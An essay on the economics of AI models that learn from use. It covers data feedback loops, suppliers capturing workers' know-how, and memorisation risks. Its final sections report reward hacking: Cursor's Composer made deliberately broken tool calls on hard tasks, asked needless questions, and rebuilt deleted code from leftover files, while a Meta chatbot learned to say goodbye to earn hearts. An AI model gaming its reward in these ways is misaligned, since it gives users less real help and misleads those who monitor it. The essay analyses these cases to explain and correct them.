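The tenfold lead matters most when the leader has finished learning and the follower has barely started. It matters little while both firms have little data, and not at all once both have reached the ceiling.

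A follower could close even the $90 gap more easily than its size suggests, because it would learn while serving customers. If a dollar next quarter is worth 97 cents today, Δ is only $12.47. A follower whose product is otherwise worth $13 more per quarter would therefore win, but it would lose money at first. The leader would cut its price to cost, so the follower would have to charge $77 less than cost in the first quarter. Its losses would last eight quarters and total $336 per customer, or about $3.4 million. If capital were scarcer, so that next quarter's dollar was worth only 90 cents, the follower would need an advantage of $34.87. Well-funded rivals can therefore overcome a data lead more easily than poorly funded ones.

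The shape of the learning curve also matters. Hagiu and Wright consider an S-shaped curve, where data are useless until a firm has a minimum amount. If both firms are below that minimum and a new technique lowers it for both, the leader benefits because it reaches the minimum sooner. If both are past the minimum and still improving, a technique that lets them reach the ceiling sooner benefits the follower, because the leader's advantage lasts for less time. A patient follower may also win if its only advantage is that it can eventually get more out of its data.

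### Loyal customers and what they expect

When firms learn only from each customer separately, the same Δ determines which firm wins, but the winner earns less. Customers foresee that a product will be harder to leave once it has adapted to them, so they demand a lower price at the start. A supplier that learns across users doesn't have to offer this discount, because no single customer's choice affects how good the product becomes.

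When a product learns in both ways, customers also have to guess which product other customers will choose. A programmer will find it hard to switch coding tools once hers has adapted to her habits, so she wants to start with the one most others will choose, since it will improve the most. Hagiu and Wright show that this can happen even if both products are free.

Customers' guesses about what others will choose also matter when a product improves during use, as Cursor's Composer does. In the example above, the follower would then need an advantage of $10.08 if customers expected each other to settle on whichever offer was best for them all, and $12.47 if they expected everyone to stay with the leader. Expectations alone can therefore protect a leader, though here they add only $2.39 to the advantage the follower needs.

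The model assumes that customers are identical and fully informed, and that one firm takes the whole market. Real customers differ, so several suppliers can survive. The model also assumes that old data stays useful forever, which is doubtful for a product that has to keep up with a changing world.

### Data that lose value

Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, treat data as a means of forecasting something that keeps moving, such as demand or the best way to make a product. They measure a firm's stock of knowledge, Ω, by the precision of its forecasts, which is one divided by the average squared error. If the firm learns nothing new, the knowledge left after one period is

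Ω / (ρ² + σ²Ω)

where ρ is how strongly the target's current position carries over to the next period and σ² is the size of its random movements. The more a firm knows, the larger the share it loses, because detailed knowledge of yesterday's position is of limited help once the target has moved.

Suppose ρ = 1, and the leader has a stock of 100 and the follower has 10. If the target moves slowly (σ² = 0.001), they keep 90.9 and 9.9 after one period, so the lead is still about ninefold. If it moves quickly (σ² = 0.1), they keep 9.1 and 5.0, and the lead shrinks to less than twofold. What a refund assistant has learned about when customers are about to leave probably goes out of date slowly, while a coding model's knowledge of the latest software libraries probably goes out of date much faster.

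Users' reactions to a model become less useful for training with each new checkpoint, even when the world doesn't change. Cursor therefore keeps its improved weights but can't stockpile reactions for later training. A rival that trained in the same way would need as many users as Cursor has today, but not its years of records.

Getting those users is still hard. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, a firm with little data makes a poor product, sells little and so collects little new data. It may have to sell at a loss for a while, as Amazon did when it lost $2.8 billion before making a profit. Firms in the model can also buy data, which helps them grow. Buying data would help a coding start-up less, because users' reactions to another company's AI are a poor substitute for reactions to its own.

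In this model, returns to data rise while a small firm is growing, then diminish. They diminish because forecast errors can't fall below zero and some outcomes are unpredictable however much data a firm has.

### Is there a threshold for monopoly?

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) simulates competition between four AI developers, one of which starts with 10% more data than the rest. The outcome depends on the ratio η/μ, where η is how efficiently a developer turns use into training data and μ is how fast those data lose value. If the ratio is below about 1.5, the head start fades and the four end up with equal market shares, but above that the developer with the head start takes the whole market.

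The general idea is reasonable, since a lead will grow if feedback adds to it faster than ageing reduces it. The number is much less reliable. Zhang and Zhang chose 1.2 as their normal case so that it would be below the threshold, and they don't measure the ratio for any real company. They also give two values, 2.8 and 1.5, for how strongly general progress devalues an existing model.

Their formula doesn't support the threshold either. It says that equal competitors become unstable when

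[η*Q* / (μ*D*)] × [θ(1 − 1/*n*)] × [γ(1 − α)] > δ₂

Here *Q* is use, *D* is the stock of data and *n* is the number of developers. The second bracket is how strongly customers favour a better model, the third is how much data improve a model, and δ₂ is the force that is supposed to keep competitors level. When the stock of data is steady, new data replace those that lose value, so η*Q* equals μ*D* and the first bracket is always one. With Zhang and Zhang's values, the left side is 2.5 × 0.75 × 1.3 × 0.65, or about 1.58, which exceeds the δ₂ of 0.6. Competition would therefore be unstable at every value of η/μ, but in the simulation it is stable when η/μ is below 1.5. Elsewhere in the paper, δ₂ makes developers that have fallen behind decline faster, which would widen the gap between competitors.

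The simulations also give a reason to doubt that a lead lasts without continued investment. In one, a developer that stops investing falls from a quarter of the market to almost nothing within three years because its rivals keep improving.

Specialised suppliers face a further danger from progress in general models, which gradually take over tasks that used to need a specialist. Zhang and Zhang write the condition for a specialist's know-how to shrink as

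learning rate < μ + ξ*g*

where μ is now the natural decay of that know-how, *g* is the growth of general models and ξ is how much of the specialist's work they can absorb. If *g* is 20% a year and ξ is 0.4, general models alone wear away 8% of the know-how every year. These values are assumptions too, but the effect is real, as Cursor found when a newer Kimi model overtook Composer 2 on its own test.

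### Lock-in without a better model

A supplier can keep customers even if its model never improves, because the customers learn how to use it. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a company that builds a product on someone else's model. Over time, its staff discover the model's strengths and typical failures and adjust their tests and instructions to suit it. This makes further work with the same family of models cheaper, while switching to a new family would mean repeating some of the learning and adjustment.

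In their model, use of amount *Q* divides the cost of adapting the current supplier's next model by 1 + *kQ*, where *k* measures how much the company learns from use. Switching has an advantage of its own. If the supplier has published a lot about its model, some of that information also makes a rival's model easier to adapt, and divides the cost of switching by 1 + η. (This η measures openness and has nothing to do with Zhang and Zhang's.) When both suppliers otherwise offer the same terms, the company stays if

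*kQ* ≥ η

If *k* is 0.03 and *Q* is 10, for example, the company stays as long as η is no higher than 0.3. Suppliers can increase *Q* by charging less at first. Xu and colleagues find that this is profitable when learning is strong, because the supplier earns the money back from customers who no longer want to leave. When learning is weak, the supplier does better to charge a high price and let customers leave.

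This kind of lock-in weakens if the experience is portable, and much of it seems to be. Mistral Large benefited from Claude's notes, and Shopify could reuse its rubric and stored conversations with a different base model. A company that keeps its lessons as notes, rubrics or stored conversations should find it easier to switch suppliers. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring the effect by giving teams different amounts of experience with one model and then comparing how much work they need for new tasks. For now, *k* is theoretical and has not been measured.

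### What user data are worth in search and shopping

Web search is the classic example of the circle, and Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) measured both of its links in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. To find out how use affects quality, they tracked how often users clicked on the top result for searches that were new to Microsoft's Bing, as Bing gathered more data on each search. Each doubling of the data raised the click rate by roughly half a percentage point. They estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

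On a curve like this, a tenfold lead gives the same advantage at any scale, rather than becoming worthless as in the example with a ceiling, but that advantage is less than two percentage points.

The second link, from quality to use, also looks weak. In an experiment with 2,354 participants, the researchers paid some Google users to try Bing and reversed the order of Bing's results for some of them. This lowered Bing's share by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, but the true effect could be anywhere from zero to nine points. In a simulation in which Google had to share its data, its share of US desktop search stayed at 88.9%.

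Google's lead seems to depend more on real preference, habit and people's lack of experience with Bing. When Allcott and colleagues asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% chose Bing. When they offered users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted, and a third of those kept using it after the payments ended. They estimate that Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if users were attentive, could switch without effort and judged Bing's quality correctly.

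The researchers consider their results about data more speculative than the rest, partly because searches new to Bing may differ from common ones. Microsoft supplied the search records, and they have past ties to both companies.

*How Important are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* reports an experiment in which user data mattered more. Researchers kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and changed only the amount of data it used. More data on rare searches improved its results. Rare searches made up 74% of the traffic and explained the overall difference in quality from Google. For some other types of search, the small engine was already about as good. The two studies can both be right, since a lead in data could matter a lot for rare requests and hardly at all for common ones.

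Amazon's sales forecasts show that the kind of data matters as well as the amount. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) predicts from theory that forecast errors shrink in proportion to 1/√*N* + 1/√*T*, where *N* is the number of products and *T* is the length of each product's sales history. Four times as much history would therefore halve the second term. In practice, longer histories improved the forecasts, with diminishing returns, but adding more products to a category mostly didn't. The forecasts also improved over time for reasons unrelated to the amount of data, which suggests that better methods helped.

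### How far this applies to language models

Like a search engine, a language model handles many rare requests, so usage data could be valuable to it for the same reason. Learning from one request can also improve its answers to very different ones, an advantage that Amazon's forecasts seem to have lacked. Peng and colleagues' reward models improved when the same amount of data came from more users, which suggests that variety in the data is useful here.

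However, a click is better evidence of the quality of a search result than most replies are of the quality of a chatbot's answer, since most follow-up messages in Peng and colleagues' sample expressed no view of the answer. A new supplier can also start with an open-weight model that already writes good code or answers questions well, so it has much less to learn from use than a new search engine, which has to learn from scratch which results people want.

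The link from quality to use may be stronger than in search. Someone who gets a slightly worse search result barely notices, but a business that pays staff to deal with each failed conversation can calculate what two more successes per hundred conversations would save. Businesses can also test two suppliers side by side before they choose. This should help whichever supplier has the better model, including a newcomer that overtakes the current leader.

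The closest evidence on frequent updates comes from Cursor, which measured small gains for Composer. GitHub achieved similar gains in code completion without using live user reactions, which suggests that other suppliers can make this kind of improvement without a stream of user data like Cursor's.

### Do the loops exist in generative AI?

*Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by economists at the consultancy Charles River Associates, argues that the forces that concentrated search and social media are largely absent from generative AI. Most people use a chatbot alone, so other users don't directly make it more valuable to them. Conversations are more complex than searches, so they are harder to turn into automatic improvements. Because AI models are expensive to run, suppliers charge for them, which lets a newcomer compete on price. Many businesses also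 use several suppliers at once.

Asoni and colleagues wrote in June 2025, before Cursor had described how it trained on live reactions, and three of the four have advised Microsoft on competition cases. Turning conversations into better weights is still difficult, but Cursor has shown that a company can improve a coding model this way several times a day. Asoni and colleagues accept that the feedback loops could return as suppliers rely more on private data to adapt their products.

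In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a 2026 paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, Abbott and Marar reject the view of regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission that a few firms with a lot of user data could gain an advantage that rivals cannot overcome. They point out that developers can collect public data, license private data or generate artificial data, and that the right kind of data matters more than the amount. By November 2024, 17 laboratories had built models that surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4, which had led the field a year earlier.

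This is good evidence that data for pretraining are not a serious barrier. It is weaker evidence about learning from use, because nobody can buy or scrape reactions to a model that has no users yet. If the right kind of data matters most, as Abbott and Marar say, suppliers that already have users have an advantage.

The same paper shows that a supplier can lose its technical lead and still lead in market share. OpenAI lost its clear lead in quality, but ChatGPT still had 61.3% of chatbot use in December 2025. Rivals built better models despite ChatGPT's huge number of users. As with Google and Bing, habit may explain more of ChatGPT's share than data does. The example is only an indirect test of learning from use, though, since the large assistants appear to run on frozen weights between releases.

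There is little evidence that usage data alone will let one supplier take over a market, but better evidence that it can prolong the lead of a supplier that keeps training its model and keeps its customers. A long lead is unlikely in the tasks where a specialised model saves the most money. These tasks are frequent, narrow and stable, so a competitor can collect enough examples fairly quickly and reach the same performance limit. A longer lead is more likely where there are many rare cases that stay relevant for years, such as unusual faults in industrial machines, because a newcomer has to wait for them to occur.

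### One model that learns from all its copies

A more ambitious claim is that a single model with many copies would keep improving faster and faster. Suppose a thousand copies work as programmers, accountants and refund assistants, and all their lessons go into one set of weights. Each improvement would bring the model more work, which would produce more lessons.

Part of this is plausible. In six months, the thousand copies would gain 500 years of combined experience across more occupations than any person could learn. A model that could absorb even a modest share of that experience without forgetting earlier skills could be extremely valuable. It would also avoid the problem in Patel's saxophone example, in which each student has to start again from written notes.

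But a thousand copies don't provide a thousand times as much information, because many of them make the same mistakes in similar situations. A standard formula in statistics gives the number of independent observations to which *m* related ones are equivalent:

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of only 0.01, a thousand copies are worth about 91 independent ones, and a million are worth about 100. Copies in different occupations would overlap less, but their lessons would also be less useful to each other, as Amazon found with different products. Some would conflict, since one shop allows refunds for 30 days and another for 60.

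Running more copies of a model doesn't make outcomes arrive sooner. A thousand refund assistants can each refuse a wholesale buyer's refund in January, but none of them can learn until June which buyers come back.

Farboodi and Veldkamp's model gives a more general reason for doubt. Pooling lets a firm reduce its forecast errors sooner, but it can't remove the unpredictable part, so growth from better forecasts eventually stops. They describe an exception in which data help a firm make lasting inventions, so each period's improvement adds to the last and growth can continue indefinitely.

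Even then, growth need not accelerate. In their simplest version, each period's improvement is

*Ā* − (forecast error)²

where *Ā* is the improvement that perfect forecasts would bring. More data can only bring the improvement closer to a fixed maximum, so after a period of acceleration the product gets better by about the same amount each time. Farboodi and Veldkamp mention another version in which each improvement multiplies the quality already reached. Growth would then be exponential, with ever larger gains, but by the same reasoning the percentage rate would level off.

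The growth rate itself would keep rising only if the copies found better ways of learning, for example by doing AI research, and kept finding them faster than they became harder to find. Handling more refunds or writing more ordinary code would not be enough.

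## Who gains when a supplier trains on its customers' work?

Learning from use can move know-how from one company to another, even if it never gives the supplier a lasting lead. Much of that know-how comes from people who do a job well but have never written down how.

### A rule about burst pipes

An insurer's staff might settle claims with an AI agent that comes from a software supplier and runs on a general model from one of the large laboratories. An experienced claims handler there knows to send a drying firm on the first day when a pipe bursts, before anyone has decided whether the policy covers the leak, because a damp wall costs far more to repair once mould has set in. The agent's drafts always delay the drying until the assessor has reported. She overrules them and types a sentence of explanation when the software prompts her for a reason.

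Suppose the rule saves $300 a claim. The handler deals with 250 burst pipes a year, so her knowledge is worth $75,000 a year to the insurer. If the agent learns the rule and applies it to all 5,000 of the insurer's burst pipes, the saving is $1.5 million a year. If the supplier sells the same improved agent to ten insurers of this size, the total saving reaches $15 million, but the first insurer no longer has an advantage over the other nine. Competition would probably turn part of the saving into lower premiums, so policyholders could gain more than any company involved.

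| Party | What it receives | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | The same salary as before | Bargaining power, perhaps her job |
| Insurer | Lower claims costs | Its advantage over rivals with the same software |
| Software supplier | Subscription fees and a better product | Its market, if the model maker sells a claims agent |
| Model maker | A fee per token, and training data if the contract allows it | Customers who move to open-weight models |

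The model maker may never receive the rule in a form it can train on. In July 2026, the standard business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft ruled out training on customers' content by default. But a model maker can compete with its customers without their data, because it sees which products sell and decides who may use its model. In 2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude while promoting its own rival coding tool, Claude Code. Windsurf was then in talks to sell itself to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* cites a clause that let OpenAI cancel its agreement with Cursor after a change of owner. OpenAI's stated reason was that it didn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms.

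### What workers do when they find out

Cullen, Li and Li (2025) report in *Labor as Capital* that AI firms often ask a client for recordings of its best staff, so that a customer-service model can copy how they solve problems. They showed 1,039 employed Americans one of two videos about what AI can do at work. Only one video explained that employers can train AI systems on records of their employees' work. People who saw that video were more likely to say they would refuse extra monitoring or document less of what they know.

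A later version of the experiment offered 971 participants $10 for their past survey data. iAfrica's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports that 41% of those who saw the explanation refused, compared with 25% of the others. Refusing money is better evidence than stating an intention, but giving up $10 is very different from hiding know-how from an employer who can promote or dismiss you.

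In Cullen and colleagues' theoretical model, withholding is sensible. Whatever the handler reveals this year improves the AI that the insurer can use in her place next year, which weakens her position when they next negotiate her pay. If enough staff hold back, the insurer gets worse work now and a worse AI later, and it can end up poorer than if it had promised not to train on their records.

Workers might also gain. O'Connor suggests in *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* that workers who help train a system can shape it into a tool they want to use, and may get more interesting jobs and higher pay. Her example is Ford, which rehired veteran engineers partly to improve its automated quality systems. Those engineers knew what the company wanted from them, whereas the claims handler may think she is only correcting a draft.

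Whether a company pays for expert knowledge can depend on how it gets it. Mercor, which had annual revenue of $450 million by late 2025, pays experts by the hour to create training material for AI laboratories. When software records the claims handler at work, nobody pays her extra. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) examined 24 major data deals and found that only seven paid the people who had created the material. The other 17 paid only intermediaries, such as the publisher News Corp and the discussion site Reddit. Software can apply what it learns from the handler to 5,000 claims a year, which one colleague could not do. This weakens the argument an employer might make that her salary covers training the software because it already covers teaching colleagues.

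### From employer to supplier

The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research institute, has a continuing project on this question that draws on conversations with firms and a review of several areas of law. *Economic Sovereignty and the Question of Post-Deployment Training* (2026) reports its early finding that model makers "may be capturing" valuable business knowledge through everyday software and agents, and that this knowledge could later support automation and competition against the firms it came from.

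One multinational consumer-goods company told the researchers that it was considering AI tools for procurement, distribution and supply-chain coordination. These activities were the core of its business and the product of decades of learning, so it saw handing over the data as an "existential threat". IFOW's *US politics is busy debating public AI ownership* (2026) adds that most British firms don't realise their know-how can become training data, but gives no figure. City AM's *UK firms unaware of how their AI data is used overseas* reports a survey by the software company Harbr Data, in which 61% of senior technology and data leaders at large UK companies lacked a full understanding of how their data was used overseas. That is consistent with IFOW's claim, but the survey covers all uses of data, not just training.

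IFOW's June article overstates the case when it describes models as learning from the tasks they perform. A frozen model learns nothing from the claims handler until somebody trains it on her corrections. IFOW has firmer evidence of what developers intend. Its *How important is non-personal data* describes earlier interviews with developers of "connected worker" platforms, which guide and record work in factories, mines and warehouses. The developers said openly that they wanted to model the practices of whole industries using data gathered at their customers' sites. Some platforms ask staff to describe each step as they do it, and some track eye movements to infer where workers' attention goes. But the interviews don't show that any developer has succeeded in modelling an industry, and none of IFOW's examples is of a firm that lost business because a supplier trained on its work.

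IFOW looked at data protection, human rights, employment, intellectual property, trade secrets, competition and trade law, and concluded that no single regime deals adequately with know-how as it moves along this chain. UK data protection law, for example, covers personal data. The claim files that reveal the burst-pipe rule contain personal data, but the rule itself does not. The insurer might argue that the rule is a trade secret, but that is harder if it has signed a contract that lets the supplier use the rule.

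The insurer could easily have signed one without noticing. Contracts often give a vendor a permanent, free licence to use the customer's "feedback", and Mondaq's *5 vendor contract clauses that quietly allow AI training using your data* warns that this word can cover users' corrections to AI output and their explanations of workflows. The sentence the handler typed is both a correction and an explanation. The supplier's contract with its model maker matters too. A lawyer writing on Terms.Law says that model vendors' default terms "almost always reserve some training right". That conflicts with the business terms of the four largest providers, but a supplier may use a smaller vendor or an account on consumer terms, so the insurer should check both contracts.

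### Who contributes by default

Software suppliers' terms vary more than those of the large model makers. Atlassian's *Data practices built for responsible AI* sets out rules, effective 17 August 2026, for products including the project-tracking tool Jira. The rules separate in-app data, such as comments and the text of pages, from metadata, such as a page's complexity or phrases that many customers search for. On 24 April 2026, GitHub began training on the interactions of individual Copilot users unless they opted out. Those interactions include code from private projects that users have open while using Copilot.

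Cursor may train on customers' code, prompts and actions when a setting called Privacy Mode is off, according to ConductAtlas' *Cursor data use privacy overview*, which summarises the terms as of May 2026. Defra's *Cursor*, guidance from a British government department, says that business accounts have the setting on automatically, while individuals have to choose. Zed, which makes a code editor, trains on a customer's data only with explicit consent.

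| Product | Training on by default | Off by default | Can one customer's data improve another's product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian, in-app data | Free and Standard | Premium and Enterprise | Yes, after aggregation |
| Atlassian, metadata | All plans, and only Enterprise can refuse | None | Yes, after aggregation |
| GitHub Copilot | Free, Pro and Pro+ | Business and Enterprise (excluded) | Yes |
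| Cursor | None (Free and Pro users choose) | Business and Enterprise | Yes, from users with Privacy Mode off |
| Zed | None | Everyone | Only if the first customer opts in |

The terms for general chatbots also differ by type of customer. McKenzie's *AI Workforce Augmentation* quotes terms under which OpenAI may train on individuals' ChatGPT conversations, depending on their settings, and Anthropic may train on Claude chats if the user has allowed it. A claims handler who pastes a difficult case into her personal account could therefore give an AI lab material that her employer's contract would have protected.

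Customers that pay for the larger Atlassian, GitHub and Cursor plans contribute the least data but share in the improvements. GitHub expects its training to help "all users". A bank whose programmers contribute nothing gets the same version of Cursor's Composer model as the individuals whose reactions trained it. In effect, much of what the models learn across users comes from individuals and small firms. Free access may compensate users on a free plan, but Copilot Pro users contribute as well as pay.

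Terms also can't protect a customer from software that collects more than it needs. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) describes a test in which SpaceXAI's original Grok Build coding tool (not Cursor) uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. The company deleted the data, but it was unclear how customers could verify this themselves. Suppliers can also keep data for purposes other than training. Anthropic, for example, began keeping users' data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days for safety work, including data from companies with zero-retention agreements.

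### The case for letting suppliers learn

Customers also benefit from this training. GitHub reports that training on interactions from Microsoft's employees raised the share of suggestions that users accepted in several programming languages. Composer's low price is a weaker argument for collecting customers' data, because it comes mostly from simulated training and an open-weight base. In the insurance example, the other nine insurers and their policyholders benefit from a rule that one company had kept to itself.

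Large customers can also negotiate. The exclusions for business accounts exist largely because big buyers insist on them, and a supplier that refuses may lose the sale. The shop with the refund assistant lacks that power. Under Atlassian's terms, it couldn't opt out of contributing metadata on any plan below Enterprise.

A company with enough money can train its own model and keep what the model learns to itself. The investment firm Bridgewater wanted a model to pick out relevant information from news stories and financial documents. General models were right about half the time, and O'Connor reports that a smaller model trained by Bridgewater's experts reached about 85%. Training accounted for only part of that improvement, because instructions written by the experts had already brought the general models to just under 80% at best. But Bridgewater's model also cost about one-fourteenth as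 much to run, and the firm kept control of its experts' judgement. The insurer could afford a hosted version of this arrangement if one rule is worth $1.5 million a year to it.

*The Real Battleground for Enterprise AI Is Control Over the Learning* (Weijin Research, 2026) makes the same argument for open-weight models, and points out that moving to a cheaper closed model doesn't help if the new supplier also controls what the model learns from use. Even if the insurer owns the model, the handler is no better off, because only her employer has kept its advantage.

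### What stays in the weights

Training on claim files creates a privacy problem as well as a commercial one. A model usually predicts the next token best by learning a general pattern, such as how settlement letters begin. But no pattern predicts that a particular customer's policy number is 481 220 937. The model can only raise the probability of those digits by storing them in some form, which researchers call memorisation. If a user at a rival insurer then starts a similar letter, the agent might suggest an ending that contains details of the first insurer's customer.

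Carlini and colleagues devised a way to measure this in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). They insert a random secret into the training data, train the model, and rank every possible secret of the same form by how likely the model finds it:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the real one)

A nine-digit number has a billion possibilities, so if the model ranks the real number first, exposure is 29.9 and an attacker can extract it. If the real number ranks halfway down the list, exposure is 1 and the attacker learns almost nothing. The researchers also trained a model on emails from the energy company Enron and recovered some of the real credit card and social security numbers in them.

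The risk of a model leaking its training data depends partly on how it is fine-tuned. In *An Empirical Analysis of Memorization in Fine-tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2022), Mireshghallah and colleagues found that models leaked most when only the final layer was trained, and were less vulnerable to known attacks when the training was confined to small add-on weights. The models they tested were much smaller than Composer, so the ranking may not hold for current products.

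Deleting a claim file from the supplier's database does not undo the changes it has already made to a model's weights. The sure way to undo them is to go back to a checkpoint from before the file arrived and train again without it. In *Understand data contribution*, Atlassian promises that when a customer opts out, it will remove the customer's in-app data from the training sets within 30 days and retrain any models that learned from that data. This is a strong promise, and it is practical for a supplier that retrains every few months.

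If a model gets a new version every five hours, removing a departing customer's six months of contributions would mean redoing about 875 updates. Even that wouldn't fully remove the customer's influence, because other users spent those months reacting to checkpoints that the customer's data had helped shape. The supplier can't go back and collect their reactions to a model trained without that data.

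Machine unlearning is meant to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished weights, typically to make the unwanted text less probable while preserving other abilities. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested methods designed to keep the model useful and found that the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Storing each weight in only four bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run, raised that to 83%. Unlearning moves most weights only slightly, so rounding can undo the change. For example, if it moves a weight from 0.412 to 0.418 and the compressed model keeps one decimal place, both values become 0.4. A supplier should therefore test the compressed version that customers will use.

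### Separate weights, aggregation, consent and payment

Separate weights for each customer prevent leaks between companies, and deleting a customer's weights removes everything learned from that customer, provided nobody trained another model on the same data. Small add-on weights make this affordable. But the insurer's model then learns only from that insurer's claims, and the shop has too few conversations for its model to learn much. Separate weights also don't stop an employee from extracting what the model learned from a colleague's confidential files.

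Aggregation keeps a shared model but limits what any one customer adds to it. Atlassian removes names and email addresses, then keeps phrases that many customers use and drops rare ones. This works for phrases like "vacation policy" but less well for difficult insurance claims, because a model often has most to learn from the rare cases that the filter discards. The filter also protects personal information better than know-how. If ten insurers each have a handler who sends the drying firm early, that rule is common enough to pass the filter.

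A stricter form of aggregation, differential privacy, adds random noise during training and gives a mathematical guarantee. For any two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one customer's records, and any set *S* of models that training might produce,

Pr[training on *D* gives a model in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on *D′* gives a model in *S*]

With ε at 0.1, one customer's records can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11, so the finished model reveals very little about them. The noise that hides one insurer's records also makes the model less accurate, because it obscures any pattern found only in those records.

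When a supplier asks a customer for consent, in practice an administrator usually decides for the whole organisation. The handler and the policyholder whose flooded kitchen is in the file have no say. Defaults matter because many administrators will never open the settings page. Zed's opt-in rule avoids treating that inaction as consent, but it yields less data.

A right to sell their own work data may bring workers little, though 70% of those in Cullen and colleagues' survey who had seen the training video favoured one. The economists' model shows why. Suppose two handlers know much the same things. An AI trained on both their records is worth $100,000 to the insurer, and one trained on either handler's alone is worth $90,000. If one handler refuses to sell, the insurer loses only $10,000, so splitting that amount evenly with the insurer gives each handler $5,000. If the handlers bargain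 together, the insurer stands to lose the whole $100,000, and an even split gives them $50,000, or $25,000 each. Selling separately can even leave workers worse off than if the AI didn't exist, because each sale strengthens the insurer's position in pay talks with the other handler.

Joint bargaining has some precedent. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that journalists at Le Monde, with their union's help, won 25% of the revenue from its AI licensing. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) proposes intellectual property protection for workers' expertise. This would give employees something to bargain with, though individual rights alone could run into the problem of the two handlers. The ten insurers are in a similar position with their software supplier. Each one's claims add little to what the other nine provide, so an insurer that bargains alone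 for payment will probably get only a small discount.

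## What does a model learn when users' reactions are its reward?

The claims handler who overrules her software about a burst pipe can judge its answer because she knows what a damp wall costs to repair. Most users know much less about whether an AI model helped them, and they often react before they know the outcome. Suppose the shop's refund assistant tells a customer that her money is on its way when the payment has failed. She thanks it and closes the chat. If she complains, she does so ten days later in another conversation, and by then training on reactions like hers may have made the false assurance more common.

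### What approval, acceptance and return visits leave out

Suppliers can reward a model for approval (a thumbs-up), for acceptance (a programmer keeps an edit) or for continued use. All three tend to rise when a product gets better. But people also approve of replies that agree with them, accept work with faults they can't see, and return to a product because they have come to depend on it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran an automated classifier over more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. It looked for conversations that could distort someone's view of reality, replace their moral judgement or take over a personal decision. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

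Ratings also differed by the kind of harm. They were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values on the AI's advice, often with regret, but above average when users had adopted a false belief with the AI's encouragement. People give low ratings for harm they notice, and someone who has just adopted a false belief doesn't know it is false.

The ratings cover whole conversations and come only from people who chose to give them. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated franker answers. Severe cases are also rare. Even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million. However, a reward that is only occasionally wrong can still change a model's behaviour, as Cursor discovered.

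### Two tricks that Composer learned

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, sometimes makes invalid tool calls. Cursor at first dropped these examples from its training data. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad reward.

Suppose a good result earns 1, a bad one earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of succeeding at a task. An honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while a broken call earns 0. Composer could learn to make broken calls in the same indirect way that Cursor Tab learned to show nothing. On a task with a 70% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of +0.4, so Composer would still try. The trick therefore appears mainly on hard tasks, where programmers most need help.

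Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. If a broken call earns −1, any attempt with some chance of success has a higher expected reward. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they noticed the problem.

The other trick was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the reward but a question could not. Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Programmers do want it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often, and the rate of edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor's engineers noticed the fall while monitoring that rate and changed the reward to stabilise it.

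### Do real users expose such tricks?

Jackson and colleagues argue that tricks are harder for a model to get away with in live use than in simulation. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and will object, so each trick becomes in effect a bug report. The argument assumes, as they acknowledge, that the reward captures what users want, and both tricks arose because it didn't. Programmers presumably disliked broken calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples. The unnecessary questions showed up in the edit rate rather than in complaints.

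Suppliers can catch cheating in simulations too. When Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks, its monitoring tools detected that the model sometimes reconstructed deleted code from leftover files instead of solving the problem. In both settings, it helped to monitor the model's behaviour separately from its reward.

An experiment at Meta tested Cursor's claim more severely, although that was not its purpose. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies from Meta's chatbot to predict which ones users would give a heart. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets one. They trained three versions of a chatbot with different weights on this reward, alongside fixed rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

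| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a friendly conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The most heavily trained version therefore learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly while the user was continuing the conversation. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, whereas Composer had learned to ask too many.

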